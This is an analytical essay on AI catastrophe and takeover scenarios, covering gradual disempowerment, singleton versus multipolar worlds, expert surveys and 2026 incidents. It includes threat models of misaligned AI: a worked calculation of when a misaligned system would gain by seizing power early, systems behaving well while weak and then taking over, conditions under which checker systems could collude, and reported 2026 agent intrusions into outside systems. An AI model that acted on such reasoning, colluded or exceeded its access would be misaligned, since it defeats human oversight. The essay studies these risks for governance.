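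The second premise is a forecast. The stable labour share doesn't refute it, because people have so far been able to move to tasks that machines couldn't do. The last premise is the least certain, and the two estimates given here are Critch's personal judgements. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that competition would gradually erode human control until humanity died out this century. Kulveit and colleagues quote him in 2024 as giving a 50% chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI.

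### Ownership, alignment and resistance

One answer to the economic part of the argument is that people could own the AI economy through index funds, or states could tax it and share the proceeds. But owners keep their wealth only as long as somebody enforces their rights. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich, so the comparison is better evidence that people would lose relative influence than that they would become destitute.

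*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes critical of the paper, accepts part of its argument about culture, agreeing that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete.

People also disagree about whether alignment would be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, regards it as the default outcome even if every AI system does what its user and developer want, because people would voluntarily give the systems more and more power. Critch holds a similar view. But Christiano's question remains a good one. If people had loyal, competent AI advisers and could see their own influence shrinking, why would so few of them ask for help in stopping it?

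In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs or autonomy may organise against AI, much as English textile workers organised to break machines in 1811 and 1812. The people losing work now are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also doubts that the process would be uniform across the world. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, for instance, and China's government has tighter control over its economy.

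This makes a smooth, worldwide slide into dependence on AI look unlikely, but resistance might still fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects that companies and workers who depend on AI could form a powerful group that defends it. Conflict between this group and those resisting AI could itself be dangerous, and he suggests that the greatest disruption might come before advanced AI arrives, from people's expectation of it.

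### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect a much less dramatic future. They call AI "normal" to mean that it is not like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. Someone could accept the description but doubt the prediction.

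The prediction relies on the difference between inventing a technology and putting it to use. A slide presentation by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a capability, such as a language model, and innovation turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion begins with early users and continues as people adapt to the product. A model's test scores don't show whether the products built on it are useful, so rapid progress on tests may not bring equally rapid economic change. According to a course summary from Aalborg University, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions can keep people in control.

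On this view, a benefits agency could control its AI systems by ordinary means, such as auditing their decisions, limiting what they can spend and letting claimants appeal to a person. For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor prioritize resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. They warn that drastic restrictions meant to guard against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

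*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar recommendation from a more pessimistic starting point. It models a gradual loss of control in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford basic needs. No single system causes this, so much of the prevention would have to come from managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

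In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035, but argues that a slow arrival doesn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a sudden jump, so slow adoption doesn't refute it. Extra time would help people notice problems and change the rules, but it would also allow skills to disappear as experienced staff retire and organisations train nobody to replace them. The main disagreement is about whether people would keep effective control once institutions no longer needed their work. The history of electricity can't settle this, because electric motors replaced muscle power while people still made the decisions.

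### What adoption figures show

The US Census Bureau asks American firms whether they use AI, and the consultancy McKinsey asks companies whether they are scaling AI agents. The answers show how fast the technology is spreading. For example, if 25% of firms used AI and the share rose by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in 50 months, or just over four years.

Narayanan describes a gap between models and useful products, so a firm may adopt AI and get little value from it. The firm can still become dependent on the system even if it doesn't increase profits.

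Neither survey measures dependence on AI. A shop that uses a chatbot to polish its advertisements and a bank whose AI agents approve every loan each count as one firm using AI. The shop could stop using it tomorrow, but the bank might have no staff left who could approve loans themselves. Surveys that count firms also give no extra weight to firms that others rely on, such as a company that processes payments for thousands of shops.

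### Measuring dependence

A more direct measure is whether an organisation could still do its work if its AI systems were unavailable for a week. Suppose a benefits agency has to decide 10,000 claims a day, and its staff could decide 4,000 without AI. The share of its work that depends on AI is

1 − 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.6.

After five working days without AI, 30,000 claimants would be waiting. If the agency lost 10% of its trained staff every year and didn't replace them, those who remained after five years could decide only about 2,360 claims a day, and the dependent share would be 0.76. The agency's use of AI might not have changed, and a survey would have recorded it as an AI user throughout.

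A second test, which follows from Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is how long the organisation could work without its staff. When American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI, they had leverage because studios needed scripts. A strike by the benefits agency's staff would achieve little if the agency could run for months without them but not for a day without AI.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several society-wide metrics, including AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount these systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking how complex laws become, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. All of these metrics are hard to interpret because nobody knows what level would be dangerous.

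Signs inside an organisation are easier to observe. The following would suit a benefits agency, a bank or a hospital.

| Question | How to find out | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Can it work without AI? | Switch the systems off in one office for a week, with emergency cover | Staff can't deliver essential services |
| Can people overrule the AI? | Plant wrong decisions and record how many staff correct, and how quickly | Most of the errors stand |
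| Can it change supplier? | Move a sample of the work to another company's model | The move takes months, or nobody knows how to do it |
| Would other services fail too? | List the essential services that use the same model or host | One fault would stop several at once |
| Will the skills survive? | Count the new staff who learn to do the work unaided | There are none |

Such tests can still miss problems. A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that deliberate tests of human oversight tend to check for the failures people expect and may overlook institutional reasons for failure, such as staff who find an error but don't act because they fear legal liability. The agency would therefore need to record whether anyone noticed a planted error and what happened next.

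Keeping people able to do the work also costs money. A bank that pays for spare staff and regular exercises has to compete with banks that don't, and the same pressure drives Critch's story. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring every bank to pass the same test. A public agency has no competitors, but its spare staff would look like an easy saving in any year when the AI systems worked.

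## One dominant system or many

In Critch's automated economy, many companies compete and nobody is in charge of them. In an older and better-known story of AI catastrophe, one system outgrows every rival and takes control. Someone who fears a single dominant system would want several strong AI developers, while someone who fears runaway competition would want fewer.

### What it takes to dominate

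Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with one decision-maker at the top. The decision-maker controls its whole domain and can permanently prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside. The decision-maker could be an AI system or a tyrant, but it could also be a world democracy or a set of global norms that includes the means to enforce them.

Bostrom doesn't regard a singleton as bad in itself. It could solve problems that rival powers can't, such as an arms race, and it might do nothing more than enforce a few treaties. But a bad one would be almost impossible to undo, because nobody would be left with the power to replace it. He counts a stable, repressive world regime as an existential risk.

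An AI system or its owner could create a singleton by gaining what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take over the world. The lead would have to grow faster than rivals could close it. If a project needed only days to go from human-level AI to something far beyond it, and its nearest rival was months behind, it would reach that level alone. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably complete it at about the same time. The leader would also need secrecy, since rivals who knew what was happening could copy the work, steal it or persuade a government to step in. Finally, it would have to face no effective rivals of other kinds, such as a state with nuclear weapons.

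If AI sped up research, a single winner would become somewhat more likely, though it's hard to say how much a lead would matter. If progress were a hundred times as fast as today, a company one year ahead would have the equivalent of a century's lead. But if leaks, hiring and copying also sped up a hundredfold, staying a year ahead would be as hard as staying a century ahead is now. Copying probably wouldn't speed up as much as research, because it depends partly on people and institutions.

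Speed doesn't settle the matter, though. Researchers have written takeover stories for every combination of fast or gradual progress and one or several winners.

| | One system dominates | Several systems share power |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in capability | Bostrom's best-known story, in which one system quickly becomes superintelligent | Critch's "flash economy", in which several systems become superintelligent within months and divide up the Earth to avoid fighting |
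| Gradual progress | A story by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which one of many systems buys more computing power, improves itself and pulls ahead | Christiano's stories and Critch's production web |

The stories also differ in what the systems are trying to do. In the milder of Christiano's two stories, they pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes, and people gradually lose control but may survive. In the other, the systems developed their own goals during training. They behave well while they are weak, then take over during a war or some other crisis, when automated systems are failing one after another.

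A system doesn't need a decisive advantage to cause a catastrophe, and rivals may make it act sooner. Suppose a misaligned system has a 25% chance of seizing power today and would have a 50% chance in a year. With no rival, it has a better chance if it waits. But suppose there is a 60% chance that another misaligned system will move first and shut it out. Waiting would then succeed only 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, so it has a better chance if it acts now. It would fail three times in four, but a failed attempt could still kill millions of people. A failed attempt could also alert everyone else to the danger, which would not happen if the system waited until it was sure to win.

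### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected highly capable AI to consist of many services rather than one system, with each service doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. None would need a goal that outlasted its task. A company that wanted a better battery might use one service to search the literature, another to suggest materials, a third to simulate them and a fourth to look for mistakes, while its engineers chose what to build.

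Other services would do AI research, for instance by producing training data or testing new designs. AI could then improve very quickly without any system improving itself, and people could have superhuman help with almost anything without building a superhuman agent. Tomašev and colleagues start from a similar network of specialists but worry that the network might become an untested general intelligence.

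Drexler later argued that people could use even very capable systems without fully trusting them, provided the systems didn't collude. One system would propose a plan, others would look for flaws in it, and people would compare the answers. A plot against the people in charge would have to include every system able to expose it.

Suppose a plot stays secret only if ten AI systems all keep quiet, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that the plot stays secret is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. If they are copies that always decide alike, it is 90%.

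The argument therefore depends on the systems differing enough in design and training that they don't share the same flaws or goals. They must also have few chances to communicate privately or build a history of cooperation. Exposing a fault has to serve each checker's own objective better than hiding it, and people have to understand the warning and be able to act on it. An organisation can arrange some of this, for example by wiping a checker's memory after each task and sometimes planting faults for it to find.

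The most immediate objection to relying on many AI systems for safety is that their developers use similar training methods and much of the same text. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so ten systems might be far less diverse than they appear. Pricing agents have also kept prices high without exchanging messages, which suggests that limiting communication won't always prevent collusion.

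A second objection is that customers may not want bounded services. A general agent that does a whole job saves them from assigning and connecting the pieces. This is close to Branwen's argument that agents outcompete tools, which the heavy use of coding agents since 2025 supports. That use doesn't refute Drexler's later argument, because a company can use general agents and still have independent systems check them, though each check adds cost and delay.

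The third objection is that competition may gradually weaken the checks. A developer that spends an extra two months on testing could lose customers to one that doesn't. A developer with no rivals could take those two months, but no outsider could force it to.

### When one failure is enough

A simple calculation shows why neither arrangement is always safer. Suppose every AI system has a 5% chance of serious failure. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one fails is

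1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

while the chance that all ten fail is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Now add a 2% chance of a shared flaw that makes all ten fail together. The chance that all fail is then at least 2%, however reliable each system is otherwise.

| | Catastrophe if one failure is enough | Catastrophe only if every system fails |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 5% | 5% |
| Ten independent systems | 40% | Practically zero |
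| Ten systems with a 2% chance of a shared flaw | 41% | 2% |

The first column applies when a single failure does irreversible harm before anyone can respond, such as when a system helps someone release a deadly virus. In such cases, ten systems are far more dangerous than one. The second column applies when any working system can contain a faulty one. For instance, if one of ten fraud-detection systems stops working, the others may still catch the thief. Ten systems are much safer than one in these cases, though the shared flaw removes most of the benefit.

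Most real cases fall somewhere between the columns. Let u be the chance that a faulty system escapes containment by the others. Without a shared flaw, the chance of at least one uncontained failure among the ten is

1 − (1 − 0.05u)¹⁰.

This equals the single system's 5% when u is about 0.10, so the other systems would have to contain about 90% of failures for ten systems to be as safe as one. A 2% chance of a shared flaw that nothing could contain would raise the requirement to about 94%. Competition would also raise it to about 94% if it made developers careless enough to increase each system's chance of failure from 5% to 8%. With both the shared flaw and competition, the requirement would be about 96%.

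The numbers are invented, and the calculation understates the risk from a single system because it ignores how the owner might use it. A system that works perfectly for a dictator doesn't count as a failure here. The calculation also counts systems rather than companies. A hundred companies with different owners and aims could all share the same flaw if they rent the same model.

The right number of systems may differ by capability. A government could restrict models that can design pathogens to a few closely watched laboratories while encouraging many suppliers of systems that detect cyberattacks.

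### What experts expected

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 people at leading AI safety and governance organisations, as well as some independent researchers, and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

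The five scenarios were a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, Christiano's two stories, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median answer for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite the similar medians. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 89% of respondents gave two or more scenarios 10% or less. Their median confidence in their answers was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

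The single-system scenario had dominated earlier discussion, but 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for it since their first year in the field. They may have done so because they had come to expect some other disaster first, rather than because they found the scenario less plausible.

The survey awkwardly defined an AI catastrophe as one that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This definition includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI could have prevented if somebody had built it in time. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett intended to include such cases but accepted that respondents may not have realised this. The scenarios could also overlap. The respondents were a small group already working on these risks, surveyed more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

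Asking which scenario a catastrophe would most likely occur in does not show which scenario is more dangerous, because the answer also depends on how likely each scenario is to arise. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one system dominates, with a 40% chance of catastrophe if it does, and an 80% chance that there are many systems, with a 15% chance of catastrophe in that case. The first scenario contributes 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percentage points of risk and the second 0.8 × 0.15 = 12. The scenario with many systems then accounts for 60% of the total risk, even though catastrophe is nearly three times as likely if one system dominates.

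Kilian, Ventura and Bailey came closer to separating the two in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by asking about likelihood and impact separately. These are the average scores out of 100 for three ways that advanced AI might spread.

| | Likelihood | Impact on security and stability |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised: a small group or a single system in a protected programme | 38 | 75 |
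| Multipolar | 66 | 56 |
| Decentralised: widely accessible | 49 | 40 |

Respondents rated centralised AI as the least likely of the three and the most harmful. But when they scored different kinds of competition, they gave an arms race a higher impact (86) than monopolisation (71). They seem to have feared both a single holder of the technology and a race to become that holder. The scores are not probabilities, and only 42 people rated impact, while 79 rated likelihood. Kilian and colleagues recruited respondents partly through AI alignment forums and conferences, and the answers of people with only basic knowledge varied widely.

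*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still found a lack of data on which scenarios experts consider most plausible. The largest of the newer surveys covers who will be able to build advanced AI, but not catastrophe. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected between April and June 2026. Respondents used a scale to predict how many actors will be able to build the most advanced systems in 2035, from two or three to dozens. They split almost evenly, with 46% expecting concentration and 54% expecting the capability to spread. Only 10% chose a point near the middle.

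Even the concentrated end of that scale has two or three actors, so respondents could not use it to predict a singleton. Most respondents were foreign policy specialists, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America. Concentration was expected by 61% of those aged 35 to 49, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. More than 60% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident or the nationalisation of a leading laboratory would concentrate the capability, and more than 65% thought that a major open-source release would spread it. Over 80% expected weak coordination between countries' rules, which would make a singleton built from shared norms unlikely by 2035.

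Some specialists have become more worried about people using AI to seize power than about AI systems seizing it themselves. Of 59 attendees who shared their views before a 2026 summit on existential security, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into the risk of takeovers by people using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. The attendees leaned slightly towards putting less effort into the risk of takeovers by misaligned AI. They were judging where extra effort would help, so a danger could score highly because it was neglected, even if it wasn't the most likely.

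A more direct test would be to ask the same people how likely the same harm is if a few developers lead in AI and if many do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a similar survey from May and June 2026, in which forecasters estimated the likelihood of major harms under different scenarios of AI progress. A version whose scenarios varied the number of leading developers instead would isolate the effect of concentration.

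### Five futures from 2025

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), who work with the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote the scenarios in *Advanced AI* for policymakers and did not estimate their probability. The scenarios vary in whether AI research speeds itself up or progress slows, and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, uses a similar method with more variables, combining six uncertainties into five scenarios.

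The online version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, gives each of its five scenarios two endings.

| Scenario | What happens | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows, and smaller models spread | AI becomes a useful tool that most people can get | A late breakthrough reaches an open model, people remove its safeguards, and automated hacking surges |
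| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | European and open models keep some competition alive | The companies use Europe's dependence on them to resist its rules |
| Diplomacy | Alarming incidents bring governments together | A treaty licenses a few companies | A pause agreed by the United States and China begins to give way |
| Arms race | The two countries run secret state projects | War | A fragile balance between blocs |
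| Take-off | AI automates its own development | People live well but no longer run the world | Misaligned systems take over |

The bad ending of Plateau matches the first column of the calculation, where one failure is enough. The company that publishes the open model adds safeguards against retraining, but one group gets around them, and nobody can recall the copies. In Big AI, the systems largely follow instructions, and the harm comes from the power their owners hold.

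Take-off shows that having many AI systems can both create a danger and contain it. In its scenario, terrorists use an open model, stripped of its safeguards, to help them design a virus. Intelligence agencies with their own AI systems detect the plot in time to cancel flights, and only a few people die. There might have been no virus if there had been only a single, well-guarded system, but the virus might have spread if there had been fewer capable defenders.

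The scenario's worst ending challenges Drexler's hope that differences between systems will keep them in check. In it, most of the advanced systems are misaligned in different ways, and many of their goals conflict. They avoid fighting because they might destroy one another. They negotiate for months, then agree to build a successor that will pursue a weighted compromise between their goals. It replaces them all, leaving a singleton.

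Whether that could happen depends on whether the systems could trust the bargain, since each would give up its power to a successor that might cheat it. In the story, they first spend six weeks learning how to build a system that reliably pursues the agreed goals. If that step were much harder, the rivalry Drexler relies on might last. The story is an illustration, not evidence either way. The Centre for Future Generations offers all five scenarios as starting points for planning, and planners can use this one to ask which systems could bargain with each other unobserved.

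### How 2026 compares

Plateau has proved the least accurate of the five. It assumed that in 2026 agents would still lose track during long tasks and a shortage of data would be slowing progress. Instead, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, and found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before.

Nobody appears close to a decisive strategic advantage. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though he runs one of them. Secrecy, one condition for such an advantage, is already partly met, since Anthropic's public report understated how fast it was accelerating. A lead could therefore grow for some months before rivals or governments could measure it.

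Close rivalry puts a developer that slows down at a greater competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed training its next model and held back general releases, but each week of delay helps a competitor two months behind more than one two years behind.

Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got into outside organisations' systems in 2026. This is much easier to explain with a common cause than with independent failures by different developers' systems. If each company had an independent 20% chance of such an incident in any year, the chance of all four having one in the same year would be 0.2⁴, or one in 625. If a common cause had raised each company's chance to 80%, the chance of all four having one would be 41%.

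That cause need not be a flaw the models share. All four companies had begun using capable agents with wide access at about the same time, and some made similar mistakes when setting up their tests. After the attack on Hugging Face became public, companies also had more reason to look for incidents and disclose them.

The UK AI Security Institute's follow-up tests are evidence against a single flaw shared by all models. In the same simulated scenarios, some models often attacked an outsider and others hardly ever did, though the difference could be smaller outside a test. A weaker explanation fits better: developers reward agents for finishing difficult tasks, which makes some models more willing than others to ignore the limits.

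In the calculation, a shared flaw makes every system fail at once, leaving none to contain the rest. But in 2026 one company's agents misbehaved in one month and another's in a different month, and most systems were working normally at any given time.

Those working systems did little to contain the faulty ones, however. At the UK institute, people noticed the activity and stopped it. An AI monitor flagged an OpenAI agent in September, but the monitor was also OpenAI's. In the Hugging Face attack, about 500 of the agents did not take part, yet OpenAI took days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. Drexler's proposal hasn't had a fair trial, because those agents had one operator and no instruction to check each other. A better trial would plant misbehaviour in one developer's agents and compare how much of it another developer's models caught with how much the first developer's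 own monitors caught.
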